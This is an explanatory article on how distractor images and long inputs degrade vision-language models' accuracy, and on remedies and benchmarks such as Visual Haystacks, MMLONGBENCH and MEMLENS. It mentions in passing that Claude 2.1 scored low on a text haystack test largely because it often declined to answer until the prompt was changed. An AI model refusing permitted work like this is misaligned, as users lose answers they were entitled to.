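Berman and Deng also tested three closed models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, on an easier task. A pattern of three to five symbols repeats throughout the stream except for one or two short deviations, and the questions are about those deviations. All three models scored between 90% and 93% on text streams of 256 and 1,024 symbols. On videos of 256 frames, they scored 51.1%, 52.6% and 51.6%, no better than chance. Newer models from the same companies have since replaced all three. Berman and Deng measured only accuracy here and did not vary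 the penalty for an error, so these results don't show whether the models would have answered less often when the penalty was higher.

Other evidence suggests that a direct instruction can change how often closed models abstain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on answerable and unanswerable questions, with either a standard instruction about abstaining or a much stronger one. The stronger instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 1.2% to 41.7% and lowered its accuracy on the answerable ones from 60.7% to 59.7%. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 4.9% to 37.2% on the unanswerable questions and fell by 6.5 points on the answerable ones.

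## Ways to reduce the damage

A model that declines to answer avoids a mistake, but it still hasn't found what it was asked to find. To get more right answers from the same set of images, a developer can send the model fewer of them, change how the model processes them, retrain it, or have it open them one at a time.

### Filtering the album first

When a model has picked the right image, deleting all the others restores its single-image accuracy. The obvious remedy is therefore to remove most of the album before the model reads it. Wu and colleagues built a system called MIRAGE for this in 2024. It works in four steps:

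1. A vision encoder turns each photograph into 576 visual tokens.
2. A small network compresses these to 32. It has 32 learned query vectors, each of which draws information from all 576 tokens through attention.
3. A filter compares the compressed photograph with the question and produces a relevance score between 0 and 1.
4. A language model with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, receives only the photographs that pass the filter, followed by the question.

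Compression alone is enough for 1,000 photographs, which take up 32,000 tokens. Ten thousand photographs would take up 320,000 tokens, more than twice Llama 3.1's context window, so the system would also need the filter. With both, it runs on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

Wu and colleagues trained the filter and the language model together. In the filter's training, they gave relevant photographs five times the weight of irrelevant ones, because a distractor that gets through may do no harm, but the language model cannot recover a needle that the filter drops. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the single-needle questions of *Visual Haystacks*, where guessing scores 50%. The second system uses CLIP as a ready-made filter in front of an older open model, LLaVA-1.5.

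| Photographs | MIRAGE | CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Object detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| 10 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 71.9 | 86.9 |
| 100 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 77.5 |
| 1,000 | 55.7 | 52.9 | – | 73.9 |
| 10,000 | 51.7 | 49.3 | – | 66.2 |

With a hundred photographs, MIRAGE answered 24% of the questions correctly after correction for guessing, compared with 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far more capable model on single images. With 10,000 photographs, MIRAGE could still run, but its score was within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing, so there is no evidence that it can answer questions about that many. The detector scored 66.2%, which shows that many of the needles could still be found.

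On questions with two or three needles among a hundred photographs, MIRAGE scored 56.8%, ten points below Gemini. On RetVQA, an older test with up to 30 images per question, it scored 67.6%, compared with 34.6% for GPT-4o. But MIRAGE's training data included RetVQA's training questions, which may explain much of that gap.

The compression lowers accuracy on single images, especially when questions depend on fine detail. Wu and colleagues measured this by training LLaVA-1.5 with and without the compression on the same data. Accuracy fell from 58.2% to 47.1% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, but only from 85.9% to 83.9% on POPE, which asks whether an object is present. The finished system, with a newer language model and better data, scored 56.2% on TextVQA. Averaging tokens, which helped models count, could also lower accuracy on detailed questions.

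### How much depends on retrieval

*MultiHaystack* tests models on 747 questions that require searching a collection of 25,652 images, 10,419 videos and 10,189 documents. Exactly one item supports the answer to each question. A retriever model turns the question and every item into vectors, then ranks the items by similarity to the question. The answering model gets the top five.

GPT-5 answered 80.9% of the questions correctly when it received the right item, but only 51.4% when it received the top five from a retriever called E5-V. The right item was among those five for 66.0% of the questions. If GPT-5 had kept its 80.9% accuracy on these questions and failed on all the others, it would have scored

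0.660 × 80.9% = 53.4%

Missed items can thus account for nearly all of the loss, leaving about two points for distraction by the other items in the top five. This is an average, and it fits the individual types of evidence less well. For questions about videos, the right item was in the top five 61.0% of the time and GPT-5 scored 60.0%, so it must have correctly answered either nearly every question for which it had the video or some for which it did not. For questions about images, the right item was in the top five 62.8% of the time, but GPT-5 scored 43.2%.

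The retriever in this approach faces distractors too. E5-V ranked the right item first for 72.4% of the questions in a pool of 1,000 items, but for only 40.8% in the full pool. The wrong items it retrieves are also likely to be the most confusable ones, since it selects by similarity to the question. The pool contains many such items by design, because it was built by searching the web for keywords from each question and keeping the images that CLIP rated as similar enough to the question.

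Filtering an album down to its top five pictures can still help when some of them are lookalikes, because those lookalikes were already in the album. Suppose an album has a needle, four lookalikes with attention scores 1 lower than the needle's, and 95 other pictures with scores 3 lower. In the simplified attention arithmetic, the needle gets 14% of the attention that goes to images, and the lookalikes together get 20%. If a filter removes the other 95 pictures, the needle gets 40% and the lookalikes get 60%. The filter removes the dilution caused by the other pictures but doesn't change the ratio of the needle's attention to the lookalikes'.

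Keeping more items reduces the risk of dropping the needle but lets in more distractors. E5-V ranked the right item first for 40.8% of the questions and in the top three for 58.9%. Keeping five items instead of one makes the model 1.6 times as likely to have the evidence. This improves overall accuracy unless the four extra items reduce accuracy by more than 38% on questions where the evidence is present. All three models tested were more accurate with five items than with one.

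Questions that require several needles are harder for a filter, because it has to keep all of them. If a retriever includes each needle 66% of the time and its misses are independent, it includes all three needles only 29% of the time.

More elaborate retrieval helped a little. Rewriting the question raised the share of questions with the right item in the top five from 66.0% to 68.8%, and a pipeline called MMSearch raised it to 70.7%. Searching only items of the right type helped more, raising that share to 75.6% and GPT-5's accuracy to 59.8%. A user who remembers that the answer was in a video could get this benefit by saying so.

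### Keeping images apart inside the model

A developer can also keep every image in the input and limit attention between images. Das and colleagues designed a mask for LLaVA-OneVision that, in the deeper half of the model's layers, allows each visual token to attend only to tokens from its own image. Text tokens can still attend to everything before them.

They fine-tuned the model with this mask on about 580,000 of its original multi-image examples and 198,000 new ones. A program generated the new examples from labelled photographs in OpenImages, a public collection. Each new example has up to ten images and one of MIMIC's four kinds of question: counting objects, listing them, naming the object that all the images share, or finding the odd one out.

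The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on MIMIC rose from 54.0 to 63.8. Because the new examples trained it on MIMIC's own tasks, results on other tests are more informative. The model's average over six other multi-image benchmarks rose from 54.2 to 57.1, and more than half of that gain came from one of them, MuirBench.

Only the half-billion-parameter version of the model lets us separate the effect of the mask from that of the data. Fine-tuning without the mask raised its MIMIC average from 26.4 to 45.5. With the mask, the average was 49.4, so the data produced most of the gain. On the six other benchmarks, the model averaged 42.7 without the mask and 41.2 with it. The two versions also differed in training method, since only the masked one used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

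The mask's effect depends on which layers it covers. The small model scored 50.9% at finding the odd one out when the mask covered the deeper half of the layers, but 28.8% when it covered the earlier half, probably because the model compares images in the earlier layers.

Das and colleagues also report that the mask reduces computation by 81%. That figure seems too high for the whole model, since half of the layers have no mask, but it is consistent with the attention between visual tokens in a single masked layer. With n images of equal size, the mask leaves about 1/n of the token pairs, so five images would give a reduction of about 80%.

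Minyoung Lee and colleagues presented delimiter token scaling, a method that requires no training, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In a few layers, it takes the marker tokens that separate images and multiplies their internal vectors by a constant. This is meant to sharpen the boundaries between images and reduce the leakage of details from one to another.

Huynh and colleagues multiplied the vectors by eight in the first four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Circular accuracy, which requires a right answer in every option order, rose from 51.4% to 55.7% with five distractors but did not change with the needle alone. The gains came almost entirely from two of the five benchmarks, CLEVR (from 36.4% to 50.6%) and What'sUp (from 52.7% to 63.2%). Accuracy on MIMIC's counting questions fell from 62.7% to 57.5%.

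Neither method blocks the route that the knockouts in Qwen2.5-VL identified, through which distractors reach the answer by way of the question's tokens.

### Training on questions with distractors

Huynh and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the same answer with and without distractors. They took 12,708 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, science diagrams, medical images and geometry, none of them from the five test benchmarks. Each question appears with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 distractors from the same source. The model learns by reducing this loss:

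L = L_CE + (λ / 4) × Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p_N), summed over N = 1, 2, 4 and 8

The first term, L_CE, is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the right answer. The second term compares two sets of probabilities for the answer options: p₀, which the model gives when it sees the needle alone, and p_N, which it gives with N distractors. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

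KL(p₀ ‖ p_N) = Σ p₀(x) × ln(p₀(x) / p_N(x)), summed over the options x

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% when it sees the truck picture alone. If distractors reduce this to 85%, the divergence is about 0.01. If they reduce it to 60%, it is about 0.23, so the loss penalizes a large change much more than a small one. The constant λ sets the weight of this consistency term.

During training, the consistency term treats p₀ as fixed. Otherwise, the model could reduce the penalty by becoming less sure about single images. The term does not depend on which answer is right, so if the model misreads the needle when it is shown alone, the term pushes the model towards the same mistake with distractors, and only L_CE counteracts this.

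The table shows circular accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five benchmarks. The mask is Huynh and colleagues' own version of the one by Das and colleagues.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Needle alone | Five distractors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7 | 51.4 | 19.3 |
| Delimiter token scaling | 70.7 | 55.7 | 15.0 |
| Distractor training with mask | 72.8 | 63.0 | 9.8 |
| Distractor training | 72.0 | 64.1 | 7.9 |
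| Distractor training with consistency term | 74.8 | 67.0 | 7.8 |

Ordinary training on questions with distractors produced 12.7 of the 15.6 points of accuracy gained with five distractors, and the consistency term added the other 2.9. The term raised accuracy on the needle alone by almost the same amount, so the drop in accuracy caused by distractors hardly changed. It seems to have made the model somewhat better in general but little more resistant to distractors.

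More than half of the consistency term's benefit came from the counting questions in MIMIC. Ordinary distractor training lowered accuracy on them from 62.7% to 55.3% with five distractors, and adding the term raised it to 64.6%. On CV-Bench, the term lowered accuracy by about two points.

Even the 2.9-point gain may be an overestimate, because it comes from the best of the four values of λ that Huynh and colleagues trained with. The four results were 67.0%, 63.8%, 66.0% and 65.2%, so the average gain over ordinary distractor training was 1.4 points.

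Attention measurements also suggest that most of the improvement came from the training data rather than the consistency term. After training with or without that term, the question's tokens attended more to the needle and less to the distractors, mainly in the middle layers where the knockouts had corrected the most answers.

The training also lowered circular accuracy on What'sUp with the needle alone, from 92.2% to 88.4%, even with the consistency term. Das and colleagues found a stronger side effect when they trained their small model on one task at a time. Training it to name the shared object lowered its score at finding the odd one out from 8.3% to 3.7%.

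Huynh and colleagues trained with at most eight distractors and tested with at most five, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last in an album of a hundred images.

### Training on longer inputs

In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model, which originally had a 32K-token context window, on inputs of up to 128K tokens and named the result MMProLong. Like the position-encoding fixes, this addresses the harm from distance and length, but mainly by training the model on long inputs.

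The training recipe uses documents of 32 to 50 pages from a pool of over 1.5 million PDFs, shown to the model as page images. A stronger model reads a section of 8 to 15 pages and writes a question with its answer. The recipe then pairs the question with the full document, so the remaining pages act as distractors. A question such as "What is the reported revenue?" might have several answers in the full document, so the stronger model must add a pointer such as "in the Introduction section" or "on pages 20–25". This pointer may also make the evidence easier to find.

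The final recipe uses about 5 billion tokens. Four fifths of the mixture consists of questions that require finding information on one or more pages, and one fifth requires reasoning, such as comparing two figures. The team also increased the base of the rotary position encoding from 1 million to 4 million, which slows the rotation so that the encoding can cover longer distances.

The table shows average scores in per cent on questions about long documents and slide sets.

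| Input length | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMProLong |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 52.2 | 59.6 |
| 128K | 48.9 | 55.8 |
| 256K | 38.1 | 55.1 |
| 512K | 19.5 | 52.5 |

MMProLong lost only about 3 points between 128K and 512K, although it had never trained on inputs longer than 128K. The original model collapsed at 512K, as expected for an input far beyond its window. The comparison is fairer between 64K and 128K, where training raised the scores by about 7 points but did not reduce the decline.

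The testers made the 256K and 512K inputs by surrounding the relevant document with randomly chosen ones, whose pages are usually easy to tell apart from the needle. In exam papers, unrelated pages misled models less than pages from the same exam did, so MMProLong's resistance to extra length may not extend to pages that resemble the needle. It did extend to MM-NIAH's web pages, where the average score at 64K and 128K rose from 20.0 to 49.4 without training on that test.

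The type of training data made a large difference. Training the model to transcribe whole documents lowered its average score on the 64K and 128K questions from 50.6% to 33.2%, and an additional stage of ordinary instruction training raised that only to 53.8%. Training on any one of the three kinds of question-answering data gave scores of 55.7% to 56.9% without the extra stage. Training on inputs of varied length gave scores 0.1 to 1.7 points higher than training on inputs mostly close to 128K, and the chosen mixture scored 57.7% while the others scored between 55.7% and 57.3%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

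Long-context training slightly lowered the average over six ordinary short-input benchmarks, from 66.5% to 65.5%. The drop was larger on MMMU, a test of college-level problems, where the score fell from 53.0% to 49.3%. When short examples made up 40% of the training data, the short-input average was 66.1% and the long-document average was 57.0%, which looks like a good tradeoff for general use.

MMProLong still scores far below the best closed models in the same comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.6% at 64K and 83.8% at 128K, so its performance on these questions did not decline with length.

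### Looking again

All these remedies give the model one fixed set of images. An agent can instead inspect its input in steps, using what it has already seen to decide what to look at next. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of this with 300 questions about crowded scenes such as streets, bookcases and maps. The relevant detail nearly always fills 1% of the picture or less. A model first sees the whole picture and can then request high-resolution crops of regions it chooses before it answers.

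The table shows results for six of the nine models tested, as averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy without crops | Accuracy with crops | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 56.0% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1% | 48.0% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 31.2% | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.6% | 28.4% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 15.0% | 22.1% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 11.4% | 1.6 |

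Cropping helped every model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the 63.0% reached by a majority vote of three people. In a control run, the testers replaced every crop with a black image of the same size. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from what the crops show rather than from the extra steps.

Across all nine models, the number of crops per question had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). GPT-5.4 requested three times as many crops as Gemini 3.1 Pro and gained less than half as many points. This suggests that choosing the right region matters more than the number of attempts. It does not show that a given model would do as well with fewer crops, since models differ in many ways and may crop more when a question is hard.

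These results apply only partly to albums. Cropping restores detail that was lost when the whole scene was scaled down to fit. Opening one photograph from an album adds no detail if the model already had it at full resolution, so any benefit would have to come from leaving out the other photographs. *VisualNeedle* does not test this, because it keeps the full scene in the input alongside the crops.

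Opening photographs separately saves computation. When a model reads a hundred photographs one at a time, attention compares about a hundredth as many token pairs as when it reads them together. The saving disappears if the agent keeps every opened photograph in its context, because the context then comes to hold the whole album again.

Separate inspection also prevents interference, but false alarms still add up, as they did for the object detector. Suppose an agent opens a hundred photographs in random order, always recognises the truck, wrongly sees one in 1% of the other pictures, and stops at the first match. It reaches the real truck picture before any false alarm with a probability of

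(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (100 × 0.01) ≈ 0.63

An agent that stops at the first apparent match among a hundred photographs would open at most about 50 on average. An agent that opened all hundred and then compared the candidates side by side could correct many of the first agent's false alarms, but it would need about twice as much processing.

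## What a haystack score says about reliability

Opening a hundred photographs one at a time takes extra work, and a near-perfect haystack score seems to make it unnecessary. The argument for trusting such a score goes like this:

- The model finds the needle at every length and depth up to its context window.
- Finding the relevant material is the hard part of real tasks.
- So people can rely on the model over its whole context window.

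Concluding from a perfect needle score that a model is reliable at that length means generalizing to every task a user might give it, usually from one kind of needle. The conclusion is false if the model does badly on even one ordinary task at the same length.

### A perfect grid and a poor memory

Qwen3-VL-235B found every conspicuous frame in videos of up to 256K tokens, but it did much worse when *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions about long conversations that contain pictures. When a question concerned a single earlier session, the model was right 51.6% of the time in conversations of 32K tokens and 29.3% of the time at 128K, half the length of the longest videos.

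The questions are harder than spotting an image that doesn't belong. Suppose a user once talked about "the bridge in this picture" without naming it, and later asks about the Golden Gate Bridge. The model has to recognise the bridge in one of dozens of pictures, then find what the user said about it in the nearby text. The other sessions come from the same generator and cover related topics, so the needle does not look out of place. A classifier built to separate the needle from the surrounding text did only slightly better than chance.

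Even for the kind of needle it uses, a perfect grid leaves room for errors. If a model has an error rate p and its errors are independent, it gets through n trials without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

A grid of 15 lengths and 15 depths with one trial per cell has 225 trials. Even if a model passes all of them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%, or six or seven wrong answers in 500 questions. It could plausibly be higher still if the testers reuse the same few needles, because the trials are then not independent. A single cell is weak evidence, since a model that fails half the time at that length and depth still has a 50% chance of passing its one trial.

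### Forty-six models and five kinds of task

If needle scores measured a general ability to use long inputs, models that did well on them would also do well on other long-input tasks. MMLONGBENCH allows the broadest check of this. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested 46 models on 16 datasets at five lengths from 8K to 128K tokens, with a sample of 100 examples from each dataset. The datasets cover five kinds of task:

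- *Needle tasks* include *Visual Haystacks* with one or several needles, and MM-NIAH's retrieval, counting and reasoning questions.
- *Passage questions* show a picture of, say, a building and ask who designed it. The answer is in one of many Wikipedia passages.
- *Labelled examples* are pictures of cars, foods, scenes or species, up to about 500 of them. Their labels are numbers instead of names, so the model has to learn the labels from the input.
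- *Summaries* cover government reports and legal documents, which the model receives as page images.
- *Document questions* are about PDFs and slide decks, also as page images.

The table shows scores out of 100 at 8K and 128K tokens.

| Model | Needles | Passages | Labelled examples | Summaries | Document questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.7 → 73.4 | 79.8 → 82.7 | 99.5 → 94.2 | 32.0 → 65.3 | 71.5 → 70.4 |
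| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1 → 72.5 | 69.8 → 70.6 | 98.5 → 88.0 | 29.2 → 62.4 | 67.5 → 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 → 57.1 | 80.5 → 67.3 | 99.0 → 88.4 | 25.1 → 42.4 | 67.8 → 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.3 → 43.1 | 67.6 → 50.3 | 98.5 → 73.0 | 20.5 → 28.5 | 71.4 → 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3 → 33.2 | 50.1 → 31.6 | 95.6 → 46.2 | 23.5 → 39.3 | 60.7 → 40.2 |

Summaries improve as the inputs get longer, probably because the testers made the shorter inputs by cutting off the end of each document, which removes material that a good summary needs. This improvement distorts the overall average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over all five tasks rises from 73.5 to 77.2 with longer inputs, but without the summaries it falls from 83.9 to 80.2.

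Wang and colleagues compared the tasks with Spearman's rank correlation. They ranked the models on two tests and took the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The next table gives the correlations at 128K.

| Needle test | Passages | Labelled examples | Summaries | Document questions |
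|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Haystacks*, one needle | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| *Visual Haystacks*, several needles | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| MM-NIAH, retrieval | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MM-NIAH, reasoning | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MM-NIAH, counting | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

*Visual Haystacks* has more natural needles than MM-NIAH but predicts the other tasks worse, probably because it was too hard for these models. Eight models have published scores on the version with several needles, and seven of them scored between 50.7% and 57.0% at 128K, where guessing gives 50%. Chance alone could produce a spread that small, so the ranking of those seven is mostly noise and predicts little about other tasks. The low correlations therefore do not show that finding ordinary objects is unrelated to reading documents. A test on which every model scores 99% would have the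 same problem. *Visual Haystacks* may start to separate models as they improve.

With 46 models, the rank correlation of 0.82 for simple retrieval corresponds to a typical difference of about eight places between a model's two ranks. Much of the agreement may come from the wide range of model sizes, because larger models tend to be better at everything. Strong models with similar needle scores can still differ widely on other tasks. At 128K, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less than one point apart on needles and 11 points apart on document questions.

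Wang and colleagues recommend document questions as the best single proxy for the other tasks. Document questions had an average correlation of 0.844 with the other four, compared with 0.841 for passage questions and 0.834 for all the needle tasks combined. With 46 models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so this lead is too small to mean much. The correlations for document questions also varied the least, from 0.81 to 0.88, which is a somewhat better reason to prefer them. The best reason is that many people use models to answer questions about documents.

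### Finding the evidence and using it

In MMLONGBENCH, models often had more trouble naming what a picture showed than finding the right passage. For one set of passage questions, the testers replaced the picture with the name of what it showed and left the passages unchanged. Gemma 3 27B's score at 128K tokens rose from 61.3 to 87.7, so the model could search that much text when it was given the name.

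Reading text in page images was another difficulty. When the answer to a document question was in plain text, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 26.2 at 128K with page images and 64.3 with text extracted by a program, although part of the gain may come from the extracted text being shorter. Reasoning before answering also helped more outside the needle tasks. At 128K, the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4 points higher than the ordinary version on needle tasks and 10 points higher on document questions.

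In MEMLENS, by contrast, finding the evidence seems to be the hard part. Ren and colleagues tested models on long conversations and then on only the relevant facts and pictures. The table shows percentage accuracy for two closed models from before the latest generation. A 32K conversation contains about 20 pictures.

| Question about | Model | Evidence only | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier session | GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 69.5 | 60.2 |
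| One earlier session | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 57.3 | 55.8 |
| Dates and durations | GPT-5.4 | 96.9 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Dates and durations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
| The last of four updates | GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| The last of four updates | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.2 | 49.1 | 46.0 |
| Three to eight sessions | GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Three to eight sessions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 32.2 | 29.4 |

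Without the pictures, both models scored below 2% on the same questions, even when given the relevant facts. The evidence-only scores in the last two rows leave out some questions that need no picture.

The drop from the evidence-only column overstates the harm from distractors, because that condition gives the facts as plain statements, while in the conversations the user mentions them in passing. A closer control supplied only the original sessions that each question needed. On questions about several sessions, this restored accuracy to 90–100%. In most of their earlier wrong answers to these questions, the models had apparently reasoned correctly from an incomplete set of sessions, although the answers had looked like reasoning errors.

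The conclusion about reliability doesn't follow even if finding the evidence is the hard part of a task like this. A user's remark about a bridge, in a conversation full of similar remarks and pictures, is much harder to find than a frame that resembles nothing around it.

Unlike haystack tests, *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with as little irrelevant material as possible, such as planning a route on a metro map or predicting a medical paper's findings from its introduction and methods. The best of six models still scored only 0.28 out of 1 over 3,443 questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.19. Hard visual tasks evidently remain hard even when distractors are removed.

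The ranking in *CLBench-V* deserves little weight. InternVL3.5-30B came first mainly because it scored 0.48 on MIRBench, a multiple-choice set that makes up almost a third of the questions, and it would come last without that set. The other five models scored between 0.09 and 0.16 on MIRBench. If the questions have four options, those scores are below chance, which suggests a problem with the format of the models' answers.

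Wei and colleagues also report that scores barely correlated with input length or the number of images. For Qwen3.6-27B, the correlations were −0.004 and −0.08. But the long inputs in *CLBench-V* belong to different tasks from the short ones, so a long easy task can hide the effect of length. MEMLENS is much better evidence of that effect because it repeats the same questions at each length.

### Effective context length

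Testers often reduce results like these to a single number. The effective context length is the longest input at which a model keeps a stated share of its short-input accuracy. If s(L) is the score at length L, L₀ is the shortest length tested and τ is the required share, it is the largest L for which

s(L) ≥ τ × s(L₀)

holds at L and at every shorter length tested.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the MMLONGBENCH needle tasks were 84.7, 82.7, 79.8, 76.0 and 73.4 from 8K to 128K. Its effective context length on these tasks could be almost anything in that range:

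| Share it must keep | Score required | Effective context length |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80.5 | 16K |
| 90% | 76.2 | 32K |
| 89% | 75.4 | 64K |
| 85% | 72.0 | 128K |

At 64K, the model missed the 90% threshold by about 0.2 points, but each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points. A different sample of questions could easily have doubled its measured effective context length. When scores fall slowly, the whole curve is more informative than the point where it crosses a threshold.

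The result also depends on the task. On document questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro never scored below 69.2, so it reaches 128K even with the 95% threshold. Those inputs were fairly easy to search because Wang and colleagues lengthened the shorter documents with pages from unrelated ones, and each question named the document it was about. When *TestHallVQA* added pages from the same exam, the model lost about 20 points.

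Lucky guesses can make a model's effective context length look longer than it is. On *Visual Haystacks* with several needles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.5% at 8K, 72.9% at 16K and 70.1% at 64K. If effective length is the longest context at which the model keeps at least 90% of its 8K score, these raw scores give 64K. After correction for the 50% chance level, the scores are 53.0%, 45.8% and 40.2%. The score at 16K is then only 86% of the score at 8K, so the effective length is 8K.

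The most serious problem is the choice of baseline. On MEMLENS questions about one earlier session, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.5 points between 32K and 128K. Its accuracy at 128K was 97% of its accuracy at 32K, which makes it seem almost unaffected by length, but only 63% of its accuracy in the evidence-only condition. The shortest conversation already contained enough other material to cause most of the loss. Effective context length should therefore be measured against the evidence-only score, or at least be reported with a description of what else was in the shortest input.

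### When a poor score misleads

A model with a poor haystack score may still be reliable in use. GPT-4o scored 50.7% on *Visual Haystacks* with several needles at 128K, which is about chance, but it answered 59.2% of document questions and 67.3% of passage questions correctly at the same length. Most of the document and passage questions are not multiple choice, so a model could get very few of them right by guessing.

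Sometimes a low score reflects the test set-up. InternVL3.5-30B scored zero on the financial reports in *CLBench-V* because they exceeded its context window. A user who splits such a report into parts might get good answers. Claude 2.1 scored low in the 2023 text test largely because it often declined to answer, and adding one sentence to the prompt overcame this. A model that fails with a hundred photographs in one input may succeed as an agent that can open and enlarge them.

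Still, failures are more informative than successes. A model is reliable over its whole context window only if it works at all lengths and depths and with all kinds of material, which no number of successes with one kind of needle can establish. Repeated failure does show that the model is unreliable under the conditions tested. How much this matters to a user depends on how closely those conditions match the intended use. Poor results on *Visual Haystacks* are directly relevant to someone who wants a model to find ordinary objects in large albums without tools, but are at most a weak warning to someone who wants summaries of reports.

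### The strongest models of late 2026

Long inputs have become much less of a problem on text. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a long conversation contains several identical requests, such as requests for a poem about tapirs. The model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the second, as Mai and Attia explain. The distractors therefore closely resemble the needle. On inputs of 512K to one million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%, according to OpenAI's figures as reproduced by the website CodingFleet. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, and 100% on inputs half as long.

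That improvement may not carry over to images. GPT-5.4 already scored 86.0% on this text test at 64K to 128K tokens, but only 49.6% overall on MEMLENS at 128K. The tests differ in more than the presence of pictures, so the gap could have other causes. Still, a model can score well on a text test at a given length and use a conversation full of pictures poorly at a similar length.

The developers' documents do little to fill this gap. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, lists long context and multimodal tasks as separate areas of testing, and high scores in both would not show how the model handles many images at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers vision under model safety, and its chapter on robustness deals with deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, rather than irrelevant images.

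The most relevant results for the newest models come from the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA). In *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark*, Doshi and Caine (2026) describe it as Google's test of how agents reason across complex visual tasks. It has 200 tasks based on files such as floor plans, scans and maps. An agent has up to 250 turns to view images, run code and search the web before it delivers a report, slide deck or other file. Another model then grades the result against about 70 yes-or-no checks written by an expert.

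*Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026) gives the overall scores from Google's technical report: 73.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 71.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 71.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 69.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Google treats the first three as tied. On the harder checks alone, those three scored 57%, 54% and 53%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026). These are good results for projects that take a professional three to eight hours, but the work still needs checking. If all 70 checks carried equal weight, a report with a score of 73% would fail 19 of them.

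MKA is not a distractor test, however. Its tasks have between 2 and 45 input files, averaging 7.3, which are there because the task needs them. No condition adds irrelevant files or cuts the input down to the essential pages. A failed check might come from a misread drawing, a wrong calculation or a badly designed slide. Google could turn MKA into a distractor test by adding twenty files from a similar project to each task and rerunning it.

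Nobody appears to have published a test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 that keeps the question fixed and adds distractor images. The controlled evidence comes from older models, most recently GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newest models may well do much better.

### Reviewing documents

The errors that matter most in document review look exactly like correct answers. They are harder to notice than gibberish or a message that the file is too long.

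One is the right kind of fact from the wrong page, such as last year's revenue in place of this year's. Wei and colleagues found errors of this type when they inspected failures in *CLBench-V*, where models attached evidence to the wrong entity, figure or page. One of their tasks was to calculate return on equity from a company's financial report:

return on equity = profit margin × asset turnover × equity multiplier

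The formula is standard, but each factor depends on figures that may be on different pages. GPT-5.4, the best of the six models, got the exact value for 26 of 206 reports. A wrong percentage looks as plausible as the right one, but errors are quicker to find if the model gives the page for each figure and someone checks it.

Omissions are harder to catch than false reports. Suppose a firm has 300 scanned contracts and asks which of them contain a certain clause, and the model lists nine. A lawyer who reads those nine will find any false reports but none of the contracts that the model missed. If the model missed seven contracts and the lawyer also read a random 100 of the other 291, there would still be a 5% chance that the sample included none of the seven.

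It is more efficient to add contracts known to contain the clause and count how many of them the model lists. If the model lists 27 out of 30, it finds about 90%, with a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points. The added contracts have to resemble the others in layout and scan quality, because otherwise the test would measure only how well the model finds clauses that stand out, such as ones in large red type.

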